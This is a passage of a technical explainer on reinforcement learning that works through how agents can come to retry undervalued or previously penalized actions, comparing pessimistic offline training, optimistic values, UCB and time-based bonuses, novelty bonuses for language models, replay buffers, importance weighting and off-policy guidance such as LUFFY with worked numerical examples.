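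The changed tasks are the more relevant comparison for a penalized action. If A improved after the dataset was collected, the data contain only rewards of −1 for A, so even an agent without pessimism would value it at −1. An optimistic policy is more likely to try actions outside the data and discover the change, but the experiments did not test whether agents returned to a particular abandoned action.

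A more cautious approach is to update the policy only when several estimates agree on whether an action is better or worse than average. One version of the method in *OGPO* (2026) does this. The paper found that value networks both overestimated and underestimated returns at the start of online training, and that this rule made the value estimates more stable. The rule prevents an update that could make A even rarer when the networks disagree about A, but allows it when they all share the same outdated low estimate, so it does not solve consistent undervaluation.

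de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, explain the initial drop in terms of the network's parameters. They gradually blended the parameters of an offline agent with those of the same agent after online training, and measured the reward at each point in between. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the blends of earlier methods performed worse than either endpoint. This suggests that online training has to pass through a region of poor policies to reach a better one. As they acknowledge, training need not follow a straight line between the two endpoints.

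Poor data coverage did not fully explain the drop. De Lara and Shkurti collected increasingly large datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the data were sufficient to learn an optimal policy, agents quickly lost their skill online. Performance also dropped with the older methods in the main experiments, although every agent began with 5,000 steps of warm-up data and kept using offline data.

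For continuous actions, SMAC trains the slope of the value estimate to point toward actions that are likely in successful recordings. Estimated values still fall as actions become less familiar, but a rare successful action can have more influence than its share of the data would give it. On all six tasks, SMAC agents moved to online training without an initial drop in performance. On four of them, they lost 34% to 58% less total reward during online training than the best alternative.

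### When to keep the pessimism

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no single method is best in all environments, and treats the choice of algorithm as one to test with limited online experience. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between preserving what the agent learned offline and adapting to new data.

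Pessimism should stay if the agent will never train online, since it could not correct an overestimate. It should also stay if a bad trial could cause serious harm. Jiang and Xie give medical treatment and education as examples of fields where experiments affect real people and accurate simulators are hard to build. In such cases, some permanent undervaluation may be acceptable for the sake of safety.

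If the agent will train online in the same environment and its offline policy is good, the designer can keep the pessimism during the first steps and remove it once the agent has enough experience of its own. Cal-QL's floor or a warm-up reduces the risk of losing skill during this change. If the environment has changed since the data were collected, or trials are easy to run, the designer has less reason to keep the pessimism.

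Before online training begins, an auditor can look for actions like A by comparing each action's learned value with its average return in the records. For A, the average is +1 and the learned value is −0.88. The difference of 1.88 equals CQL's penalty, so pessimism accounts for all of it. In tasks with many steps, the comparison is less exact because the recorded returns also depend on what the earlier policy did next. An action with high recorded returns and a low learned value may be undervalued, or its returns may have been lucky, and the auditor can use forced trials to find out which.

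## When optimism and exploration bonuses are enough

Optimism raises value estimates for actions with little data, so that the agent tries them. A designer can set optimistic initial values or add an exploration bonus to actions the agent has tried rarely or not recently. Whether either method gets the agent to try a penalized action again depends mainly on what the bonus measures.

### Optimistic starting values

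The simplest method is to start every estimate above any reward the agent could receive. Suppose the estimates for A and B both start at 2, the step size α is 0.1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Every disappointing reward lowers the estimate of the action that produced it, so the agent switches between the two without any random choices. After n trials that each give −1, A's estimate is:

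Q = −1 + 3(0.9)ⁿ

A's estimate falls to 0.43 on its seventh trial, at step 34. B's estimate approaches 0.5 from above, so the agent never takes A again. The agent finds out about an improvement in A if it happens before step 34, but not later.

An optimistic starting value also has almost no effect by the time a late penalty arrives. If A gives +1 for its first 100 trials, the starting value's weight in the estimate falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Three penalties in a row are then enough to push A's estimate below 0.5. With a plain average, the first reward replaces the starting value completely.

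Optimistic starting values protect against early bad luck. If A's true average is +1 but its first reward is −1, its estimate only drops to 1.7, and the agent soon tries A again. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) applied the same idea to an agent that learns a model of its environment, and proved that a sufficiently optimistic starting model leads to a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

### Upper-confidence bonuses

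Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each action's average reward and take the action with the highest total. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use the standard bonus for rewards between 0 and 1, which is √(2 ln t / n). Here t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the agent has taken the action. Rewards between −1 and 1 have twice the range, so the bonus doubles and the total becomes:

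average reward + √(8 ln t / n)

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent rewards in this range, the probability that the true mean exceeds the observed average by more than b is at most e^(−nb²/2). Setting b equal to the bonus makes this bound 1/t⁴.

This rule quickly corrects for early bad luck. If A gives −1 on step 1 and B gives 0.5 on step 2, the agent tries A again on step 5.

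The wait is much longer after many penalties. If A has given −1 in all n trials, its bonus exceeds the estimated gap of 1.5 when:

t > e^(1.5²n/8) ≈ e^(0.28n)

The waiting time is about 280 steps after 20 penalties and about 1.6 × 10¹² steps after 100. The first figure is too low because it ignores B's own bonus. With that bonus included, the agent returns to A at about step 1,400. In the long run, each additional penalty multiplies the waiting time by about 1.3.

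An agent that has used this rule from the start would not collect 100 penalties in any realistic time. The problem arises when a designer adds the bonus to an agent that previously explored in another way. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1, for example, takes A on 5% of its steps and collects 100 penalties in about 2,000 steps.

Once the agent retries A, the bonus lasts long enough for the agent to finish correcting its estimate of A. After 20 penalties, a first reward of +1 raises A's average from −1 to −0.90, while the bonus falls only from 1.70 to 1.66. Their sum rises, so the agent takes A again immediately. It keeps taking A through the 61 retrials needed to lift A's average above 0.5. If A still gives −1, the sum falls and the agent goes back to B.

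The long wait after 100 penalties follows from the assumption that an action's average reward never changes. Under that assumption, 100 consistent penalties practically rule out bad luck. But they don't show whether the penalty has since ended.

### Bonuses for time since the last trial

Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent gives each action a bonus of κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action and κ sets the bonus's strength. With κ = 0.05, A's bonus reaches 1.5 after 900 steps without A, however many penalties A has received. B's bonus stays near zero because the agent keeps taking B.

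| Method | A returns after 20 penalties | A returns after 100 penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic starting values | never | never |
| Upper-confidence bonus | at about step 1,400 | at about step 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Time bonus, κ = 0.05 | 900 steps after its last trial | 900 steps after its last trial |

The time bonus also handles large penalties better than softmax selection does. If the agent valued A at −10, the gap would be 10.5 and the wait would be 44,100 steps, whereas softmax at a temperature of 0.5 would need over a billion visits.

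The time bonus drops to zero as soon as the agent retries A. With α = 0.1, the first retrial raises A's estimate only to −0.8, so the agent waits another 676 steps before the next one. A needs 14 retrials, which take about 3,200 steps in total. A Dyna agent can finish sooner because it also keeps a model of the last reward and next state that followed each action, and practices on this model between real steps. After a single retrial, the model contains a reward of +1 for A, and 14 practice updates raise A's estimate above B's without further real trials.

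If A never improves, the agent loses 1.5 every 900 steps, or 0.0017 per step, compared with 0.075 per step for the ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1. For an action with a gap of g, the agent waits (g/κ)² steps between retrials and loses g each time, so it loses about κ²/g per step. The loss is therefore largest for actions that are only slightly worse. The agent would retry an action with a gap of 0.1 about every four steps and lose 0.025 per step. Lowering κ reduces this loss, but halving κ makes every wait four times as long.

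Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a test of Dyna-Q+ in a maze where a wall separates the start from the goal. At first, the only way past the wall is around its left end. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens at the right end while the old one stays open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but ordinary Dyna-Q, which has no exploration bonus, never did.

The old route still worked, so the ordinary agent never experienced anything that contradicted its model. More practice on that model strengthened its preference for the old route. Random exploration was unlikely to help. If the shortcut required eight consecutive moves that the agent rated as inferior, the probability of making all eight with ε = 0.1 and four directions would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

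The choice of bonus therefore depends on why the value is low. A count-based bonus such as UCB suits an action that had bad luck in a few trials. It also suits an action that the agent has never tried but undervalues because of generalization, since that action's count is zero. A time bonus suits an action whose penalty has ended, or one that became better as the agent's behavior improved, like the route along the cliff edge. It can also help after pessimistic offline training. CQL left A rated 1.4 below B, and a time bonus with κ = 0.05 would lead the agent to retry A after about 780 steps. If the action is truly harmful, either bonus only makes the agent repeat the harm.

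### Reaching back through a sequence of actions

A bonus on A cannot influence an agent that never reaches the state where A is available. Deep Sea, a test task from Ian Osband and colleagues, shows how serious this can be. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row at each step while moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry no penalty. The bottom right corner holds a reward of 1, which the agent can reach only by moving right every time, for a total return of 0.99.

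Moving right is thus a penalized action at every step until the agent has found the reward. An agent that moves at random has about a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of finding it in each episode, so it needs about a million episodes on average for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. If the agent learns from the small penalties to prefer left and explores with ε = 0.1, it moves right only 5% of the time, and its chance of finding the reward for N = 20 falls to about 10⁻²⁶ per episode.

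Directed exploration avoids this exponential growth. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the best algorithms need a number of episodes proportional to SAH³/ε² in the hardest tasks, apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the accepted shortfall in return. For Deep Sea with N rows, this grows like N⁵. Going from 20 to 40 rows therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 32, compared with about a million for random exploration.

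To achieve this, the agent must pass bonuses back to earlier actions by bootstrapping. When it updates the value of moving right, it includes the bonuses for the next state's untried actions in that state's value. An untried action near the bottom then raises the value of the move before it, and after enough updates the bonus reaches the starting corner. There it only has to outweigh penalties that total 0.01.

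Discounting weakens the effect of distant bonuses. With γ = 0.99, a bonus 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, but with γ = 0.9 it keeps only 0.5%. A designer who uses a low discount factor may need a much larger bonus for distant actions than for near ones.

Adding up the bonuses along a path can also exaggerate the agent's uncertainty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Count Counts* that the agent should add the variances of the steps, then take the square root. If each of 100 steps has a variance of 1, the uncertainty about the total is √100 = 10. An agent that adds 100 separate bonuses of 1 gets 100 instead, and may spend far too much time exploring paths just because they are long.

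### Optimism outside the neural network

Optimistic starting values are even less reliable in a neural network than in a table. A designer can make all the network's initial outputs high, but training on familiar actions also changes the estimates for untried ones. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* with ten networks whose outputs all began around 3. After training on a few data points, the networks gave widely different values at other points. In tasks without negative rewards, the usual starting values near zero are pessimistic, because no return can be below zero.

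Many agents add exploration bonuses to the reward for the action they have just taken, which can make the problem worse. Rashid and colleagues give the example of two actions with rewards of 0.1 and 1, both initially estimated at zero. A greedy agent picks one at random, the estimate for that action rises, and the agent never tries the other. Adding a bonus to the reward raises the chosen action's estimate further. In the running example, B would receive the bonus at every step, while A's estimate stayed at −1.

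Their method, OPIQ, keeps the source of optimism outside the network. It adds a bonus to the network's estimate Q whenever the agent compares actions:

Q⁺ = Q + C / (N + 1)ᴹ

N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and C and M are constants. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose its action and to calculate the value of the next state, so the bonus raises the value of untried actions and of the earlier actions that lead to them.

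Rashid and colleagues compared OPIQ with other DQN-based agents on three tasks with rare rewards. In a maze, OPIQ found the goal and the other methods failed. A version of OPIQ that used the bonus only to choose actions also succeeded, and that use of the bonus was its only difference from one of the failed agents, which received count bonuses in its rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, significantly more than the other agents.

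OPIQ's bonus does not grow with time, so it can't bring back an action after a long series of penalties. With C = 10 and M = 1, the bonus alone would make the agent try A six times within about 65 steps. A's bonus is then 1.43, below the gap of 1.5, and it never rises again. If A improves after that, something other than the bonus has to make the agent retry it.

### Pessimistic underexploration

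Some agents act on pessimistic estimates even during online training. SAC and similar algorithms for continuous actions use the lower of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimation. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) found that this can also stop an agent from trying better actions. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates there and no longer samples actions far enough away to reveal the error, a problem they call pessimistic underexploration.

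Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) uses separate estimates for exploring and for learning. The mean of its two critics' estimates is μ, and half the difference between them is σ, a measure of uncertainty. The lower of the two estimates equals μ − σ. OAC explores with a higher estimate, μ + βσ, where β sets the amount of optimism. It still trains its critics and main policy with a pessimistic estimate, so optimism affects them only through the data the agent collects.

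In a simplified version with two actions, suppose two critics estimate the value of A at 0.9 and −0.1, and both estimate B at 0.5. A pessimistic agent uses the lower estimate for A, −0.1, so it takes B. With β = 1, the optimistic estimate for A is 0.9, so the exploring policy takes A. But if both critics have learned from the same old penalty and estimate A at −1, σ is zero and no value of β changes the estimate. OAC helps when its critics' estimates for an action differ, but an outdated penalty may leave those estimates identical.

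OAC also explores only near its main policy. With a single continuous action, such as the force of one motor, its exploration policy shifts the average action by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that the optimistic estimate favors. The constant δ limits how much the exploration policy can differ from the main policy. If δ is 0.5, the shift is one standard deviation. Staying near the main policy makes disastrous actions less likely, but if the main policy's standard deviation has become very small, the shift may be too small to reach the penalized action.

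Ciosek and colleagues found that OAC's average return on a simulated humanoid robot was 5,033, about 10% higher than SAC's 4,586. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on a four-legged robot and about the same on a two-legged walker. When they replaced the optimistic estimate with the pessimistic one but kept the shift, performance fell on the humanoid and changed little or not at all on the other robots.

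In *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) found a related problem on two Atari games. A version of SAC for discrete actions underestimated values when it used the lower of two critics' estimates. With a single critic, it overestimated values but scored much better.

In *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2021) used two policies and took whichever suggested action had the higher estimate. They tested this in a simple mining game with a reward of 1 at a nearby mine and 4 at a more distant one on the other side. An agent with one policy mostly went to the nearer mine, while an agent with two visited the richer mine far more often. The single-policy agent had only one critic, so the experiment shows that a policy can get stuck even without a pessimistic estimate.

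All of these experiments used the relatively small networks of their time, so the 10% gain may not carry over to the larger, regularized critics in newer agents. Some forms of regularization affect σ, OAC's measure of uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues, for example, train their critics to give similar estimates. This can reduce underestimation, but it also makes σ smaller, so an OAC agent with such critics would explore less. A designer should compare optimistic and ordinary exploration using the critics the agent will have.

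More recent evidence on exploration bonuses comes from agents with memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested two novelty bonuses on several tasks. In one task with rare rewards, one type of network needed 12.6 million steps of experience to reach lasting success without a bonus and 0.7 million with one. In another task, agents succeeded reliably only with a bonus, and in a third the bonuses made no difference. An agent without memory gained little, because it could not remember the cue it found by exploring.

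### Novelty bonuses for language models

An agent in a maze can count its visits to each square, but simple counting does not work for language models because they rarely write exactly the same long response twice. *CDE* (2025) tried grouping responses with a hash function, which assigns each response to a numbered cell, but most responses landed in the same or neighboring cells.

Song and colleagues instead counted final answers to math problems. The models they tested gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. The bonus for an answer that has appeared N times is 1/√N multiplied by a small constant. This helped models solve more of the training problems but did not reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus made the models repeat wrong answers. The answer to a math problem doesn't change, so a single reward of 0 shows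 that an answer is wrong.

Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer receives a positive signal if it has appeared fewer than four times and a negative one if it has appeared more than four times. The constant works like the high baselines described earlier, because each time the model repeats a familiar answer, the negative signal makes its other answers more likely.

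On one training set, this version raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3% to 41.9%, while the plain bonus lowered it to 39.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the constant raised accuracy on a single attempt from 21.8% to 24.3% but lowered the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 47.4% to 44.8%.

Zhang and colleagues estimate visit counts with a second network. Each time the model reaches a state (the text written so far), the algorithm flips 20 coins and records each result as +1 or −1. The network learns to predict the results for that state. After n visits, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its n flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. The average of the network's 20 squared outputs therefore estimates 1/n. The method also works for states that only resemble visited ones, because the network gives similar states similar outputs.

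The MERCI method also limits the bonus so that it can't give a wrong answer a positive advantage. If a response has an advantage of −1 and the limit is 50%, the bonus can raise the advantage to −0.5 at most. An unusual response that fails therefore still becomes less likely, but more slowly. The bonus has no effect when every response in a group fails, because the advantages are then zero and so is the limit.

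Adding MERCI to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 40.5% to 42.2%, and adding it to DAPO raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, MERCI recovered only part of what training had lost. The original model solved 94.6% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 82.9% after training with GRPO and 85.6% when MERCI was added.

A bonus can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, trained three small models on mathematics and gave correct responses an extra reward for novelty. They measured novelty by how badly a trained network predicted the outputs of a fixed, random one. The prediction error is large for responses unlike those seen before. Adding this bonus to DAPO lowered each model's average mathematics score by about half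 a point or less. On tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the models did worse than before training.

Their solution, like OAC's, separates exploration from learning. They train one or more copies of the model as explorers with the novelty bonus. They discard the explorers' responses that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keep the shortest remaining one for each problem. A separate student model learns to imitate the kept responses, then trains with a reward for correct answers alone. The full method repeats this process over several rounds.

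The table compares average accuracy on a single attempt. The studies used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Type of bonus | Model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts (Song and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 39.7 |
| Answer counts minus a constant (Song and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Limited bonus from estimated counts (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.2 | 44.9 |
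| Novelty bonus for the model itself (Punjwani and Goldblum) | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| Novelty bonus for separate explorers (Punjwani and Goldblum) | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 51.8 |

More training alone does not explain the gain in the last row, since DAPO reached only 47.3 with four times as many steps. But some of the gain may come from imitating short, correct solutions rather than from novelty. The paper's comparison of bonus strengths cannot rule this out because every explorer in it had some bonus.

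Some tasks may not need a novelty bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) rewarded a search agent for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent gained fewer new abilities than one trained only for correct answers. The original model already used more than 40 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus had little variety to add. The evidence against the bonus is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

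Several methods give the exploration bonus only to correct responses. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when incorrect responses could also receive it, because the model could earn more reward by writing novel nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) has the same restriction and compares each response with stored earlier ones. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers to which a frozen earlier version of the model assigns low probability, so the standard of novelty stays fixed.

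The model receives the bonus only after it has produced a response with a correct answer. The bonus therefore protects correct methods that the model still uses occasionally, but it does little to bring back a penalized method that has almost disappeared.

### Conditions for a successful retrial

A bonus can correct an undervalued action only if the agent applies the bonus when choosing between actions, including those it has not taken recently. A bonus that arrives only with the reward can reinforce a retry, but it cannot cause the first one. If the action is several steps away, part of the bonus must also go to the steps that lead to it.

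The bonus also has to exceed the estimated gap before the run ends, which an auditor can check from the agent's settings. For a gap of 1.5 with 10,000 steps left, a time bonus needs a κ of at least 0.015 to produce even one retrial. A UCB bonus may never become large enough if the agent has already recorded 100 penalties.

The bonus also has to last long enough for the agent to correct its estimate. Suppose a designer gives A a temporary bonus of 2 and removes it after ten retrials. With α = 0.1, A's estimate has risen only to 0.30, so the agent goes back to B. Four more retrials would have raised the estimate above 0.5, which is what A needed. A time bonus disappears after each retrial but eventually returns, so the correction takes longer but still succeeds.

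Finally, the agent has to survive the retries, and none of these bonuses accounts for that. With κ = 0.05, an agent retries a permanently bad action A about 1,000 times in 900,000 steps, so even a small risk of permanent damage per trial adds up. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning all at once is an open problem.

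A simple precaution is to cap the bonus. With a cap of 2, the agent would still retry A after 900 steps, but it would never retry an action it values at −10. This works only if dangerous actions received much larger penalties than harmless ones. The agent also will not discover if a dangerous action becomes safe.

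## When data from other policies are enough

An agent that avoids action A can still learn that A has improved if someone else tries it. But off-policy data correct its estimate of A only under four conditions:

- They include trials of A in the states where the agent undervalues it.
- Those trials took place after A improved.
- The agent gives them enough weight against its other data.
- The learning rule lets them raise the estimate.

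The estimate stays low if even one condition is not met. In the earlier CQL example, every recorded trial of A gave +1, but the algorithm's penalty still kept A's value at −0.88.

### Old and new trials in a replay buffer

Many off-policy agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 old trials of A, each with a reward of −1, and another agent adds n new trials with a reward of +1. Repeated training moves the estimate toward the average:

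(n − 1,000) / (n + 1,000)

This exceeds B's value of 0.5 only when n is above 3,000. An agent that learned from each reward once, in order, needed 14 retrials at a step size of 0.1. With replay, the agent keeps learning from the old rewards, so a constant step size only makes the estimate fluctuate around the buffer's average.

A buffer that discards its oldest data adapts faster. Suppose it holds the latest 20,000 steps and A makes up 5% of both the old and the new data. It then always contains 1,000 trials of A, and their average passes 0.5 once more than 750 of them are new, which takes about 15,000 steps. An unlimited buffer would need 3,001 new trials, which would take about 60,000 steps. But a small buffer also discards the rare records of real dangers.

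If the operator knows when A changed, it's better to delete only A's older records. A single new trial then gives an average of +1, and the agent keeps its old data on B. If the date is uncertain, the operator can give recent trials more weight. With ten times the weight, 301 new trials are enough.

Prioritized replay samples records more often when they disagree with the current estimate. This helps at first, because the new trials of A have the largest errors. But as the estimate rises, the old trials have larger errors and the agent samples them more. If the sampling probability is proportional to the error and nothing corrects for the uneven sampling, the estimate Q settles where:

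n(1 − Q)² = 1,000(1 + Q)²

Reaching Q = 0.5 then takes 9,000 new trials, three times as many as with uniform sampling. Standard implementations correct for at least part of the uneven sampling, which brings the number back toward 3,000.

### Importance weighting

To estimate the value of A in a one-step task, the agent can simply average A's trials. It needs weights when it evaluates a whole policy, or when the return depends on later actions that the data policy chose differently. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by:

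w = π(a) / π₀(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action under the policy the agent is evaluating, and π₀(a) is its probability under the policy that collected the data. Suppose the data policy took A 1% of the time and the agent is estimating the value of always taking A. Each trial of A then gets a weight of 100, and each trial of B gets zero.

The weighted average is unbiased but very noisy. A dataset of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no trial of A, in which case the estimate is 0. One trial gives an estimate of 1, and two give 2. The variance per record is 1/π₀(A) − 1, or 99. By the formula for forced trials, the agent needs about 2,450 records to detect A's advantage of 0.5 over B, even though A's reward has no noise. If the data policy took A 0.1% of the time, the agent would need about 24,700 records.

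*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes how this problem grows with the number of actions, because many actions then have few or no trials in the data. A model that predicts the missing rewards avoids the large weights, but its extrapolations can be badly biased.

Designers often cap the weights to reduce the noise, and this can undervalue A again. With a cap of 10, the expected estimate for always taking A is 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1, which is below the 0.5 for B. The cap lowers positive estimates most for the actions that the data policy took least often.

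In a task with several steps, the weights multiply. Suppose the agent's policy takes one of two actions 90% of the time in every state, and the data policy took it 10% of the time. The average squared weight is 8.1 for one step and about 35,000 for five. A dataset of 100,000 five-step sequences then contains roughly as much information as three sequences from the agent's own policy.

Accurate weights do not guarantee fast learning either. Aouali found that with very many actions, optimizing the policy can be harder than estimating its value. One reason is that softmax updates are tiny for rare actions, even if the value estimates are exact. Aouali recommends objectives based on the logarithm of the probability, which avoid this problem. These objectives consistently outperformed more sophisticated value estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

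### Values that depend on later values

One-step Q-learning avoids long products of weights by bootstrapping from its estimates for later actions. If one of those estimates is low, it can keep A's estimate low no matter how many trials of A the data contain.

Suppose action A gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with a single action, D. D's reward is now +1, but the agent still values D at −1. Without discounting, the target for A is 0 + (−1) = −1, and more records of A would not change it. A few new trials of D would correct D's value, after which even old records of A would give the right target of +1. The agent needs recent data for the action whose reward has changed, which may not be the action it avoids.

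The order of the updates also affects how quickly a correction spreads. In a chain of 20 actions with a step size of 1, replaying the records in their original order moves a correction at the end back by one action per pass, so it takes 20 passes to reach the start, while replaying them in reverse takes only one pass.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, studied this problem under the name "corrective feedback". In a bandit task, an agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them. With bootstrapping, a visit can leave an error unchanged or increase it, because the target is itself an estimate. Their main example was a tree with seven states and rewards only at the ends of the branches. The agent visits the root in every episode but each end state far less often, so it makes most of its updates before it has learned the values they depend on. When states share features, these updates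 can also make correct values wrong.

Q-learning can provably need a number of update rounds proportional to γ^−H in a family of tasks with 2^H states, even if it has all the data and its features can represent the right values almost perfectly. The same bound holds whether the agent trains on its latest data or on a replay buffer. With H = 20, γ^−H is about a million when γ = 0.5, but only about 8 when γ = 0.9 and 1.2 when γ = 0.99. More data therefore may not solve the problem, but the bound doesn't imply a long delay at the discount factors designers usually choose.

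Their remedy, also called DisCor, trains a second network to estimate the error Δ in each value. It then weights each record by:

exp(−γΔ(next) / τ)

Δ(next) is the estimated error in the value of the next state and action, and τ is a temperature. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, a record whose next value is off by 2 counts about 14% as much as one whose next value is correct. On ten simulated robot tasks learned together, the method raised the success rate of SAC by half. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven of the tasks, while SAC had made progress on three. The gains on easier standard tasks were small.

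DisCor can work only with errors that show up in the data. If the buffer contains only old trials of D, the estimate of −1 matches every record and the estimated error is close to zero. DisCor then gives full weight to an outdated target.

### Learning only from another agent's experience

Even data that trained one agent well may not train another. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of DQN-type agents on Atari games. One agent played and learned as usual. The other started with different random parameters and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose an action during training. In tests, the passive agent usually did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

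In a stricter version, the researchers trained one agent, copied it and stopped the original from learning. The copy continued to train on data from the original's policy. Although it started by playing just as well as the original, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues traced the failure mainly to actions that were rare in the data. The network's estimates for these actions could drift, and an estimate that drifted too high could change the agent's behavior. With ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, a buffer of a million steps contains only about 560 random trials of each action, spread over all the states of the game. Like an offline agent, the passive agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action.

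Bootstrapping made the errors larger but did not cause them. Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets closed only a small part of the gap. The copied agent also failed when it learned only to predict recorded returns. More random behavior by the active agent helped. A larger buffer also helped, but it mostly delayed the decline. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse.

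The most effective remedy was to let the passive agent act. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own actions, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. RLPD and warm-start RL, described earlier, also rely on the agent's own experience.

Another agent's data can therefore supply the first evidence that a penalized action A has improved, but the learner should then try A for itself where this is safe. An auditor should test how the trained agent behaves and not assume that it performs as well as the agent that supplied the data.

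### Solutions from a stronger language model

If a language model trained with GRPO has almost stopped using a correct method, a stronger model's solution can provide an example without a long wait for the trained model to produce one itself. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds one such solution to each group of responses. In the experiments, each group contained seven responses to a mathematics problem from the model being trained and one verified solution from DeepSeek-R1.

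LUFFY calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all eight responses from that response's reward. If the model's seven responses are all wrong, the average is 1/8, so the added solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong response has −0.125. If four are right, the added solution's advantage is 0.375. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the added solution has no effect. LUFFY can therefore help revive an abandoned method when the model's usual method fails, but not when the usual method works every time.

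The stronger model's solutions also contain tokens to which the learner assigns low probability. LUFFY treats the stronger model's probability for every token as 1 instead of calculating true importance weights, because published solutions come without these probabilities and the two models may divide text into tokens differently. The weight then equals the learner's probability π for the token, and the update to the token's preference is proportional to π(1 − π), which is close to zero for unlikely tokens, including those the learner most needs to learn.

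Yan and colleagues found that this plain mixing brought quick early gains but made entropy collapse faster than ordinary GRPO, and accuracy eventually leveled off near that of ordinary training. To prevent this, LUFFY replaces the weight π with π/(π + c), where c = 0.1. The update becomes proportional to:

[c / (π + c)²] × π(1 − π)

The table compares its size for an advantage of 1 with the sizes for plain mixing and supervised imitation, which trains the model directly to reproduce the solution.

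| Token's probability | Plain mixing | LUFFY | Supervised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.999 |

LUFFY strengthens the update for tokens with a probability below about 22% and weakens it for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, credits this with preventing entropy collapse. But the increase is at most tenfold, so a token with a probability of one in a million gets an update of only about 0.00001. Supervised imitation would raise such a token's probability much faster.

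The next table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised imitation | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Unlike LUFFY, imitation considerably lowered performance outside mathematics. But LUFFY beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only half a point on those other subjects, and it did slightly worse on Minerva, a mathematics test. Its clearest success was with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed there because the model hardly ever produced a correct answer, while LUFFY's training reward rose steadily.

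*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses LUFFY as a baseline for a different approach, in which the model starts from the opening of an off-policy solution. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts from the beginning, but in about 3% if it starts with the first five choices already made. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 22%. However, if training covers only the part the model writes, a penalized choice in the supplied opening gets no direct update and can become more likely only through parameters it shares with later choices.

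LUFFY also needs some tuning. *Reuse your FLOPs* tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for the constant c, which allow maximum increases of 100, 10 and 5 times, and chose 0.1.

### Help from a mentor

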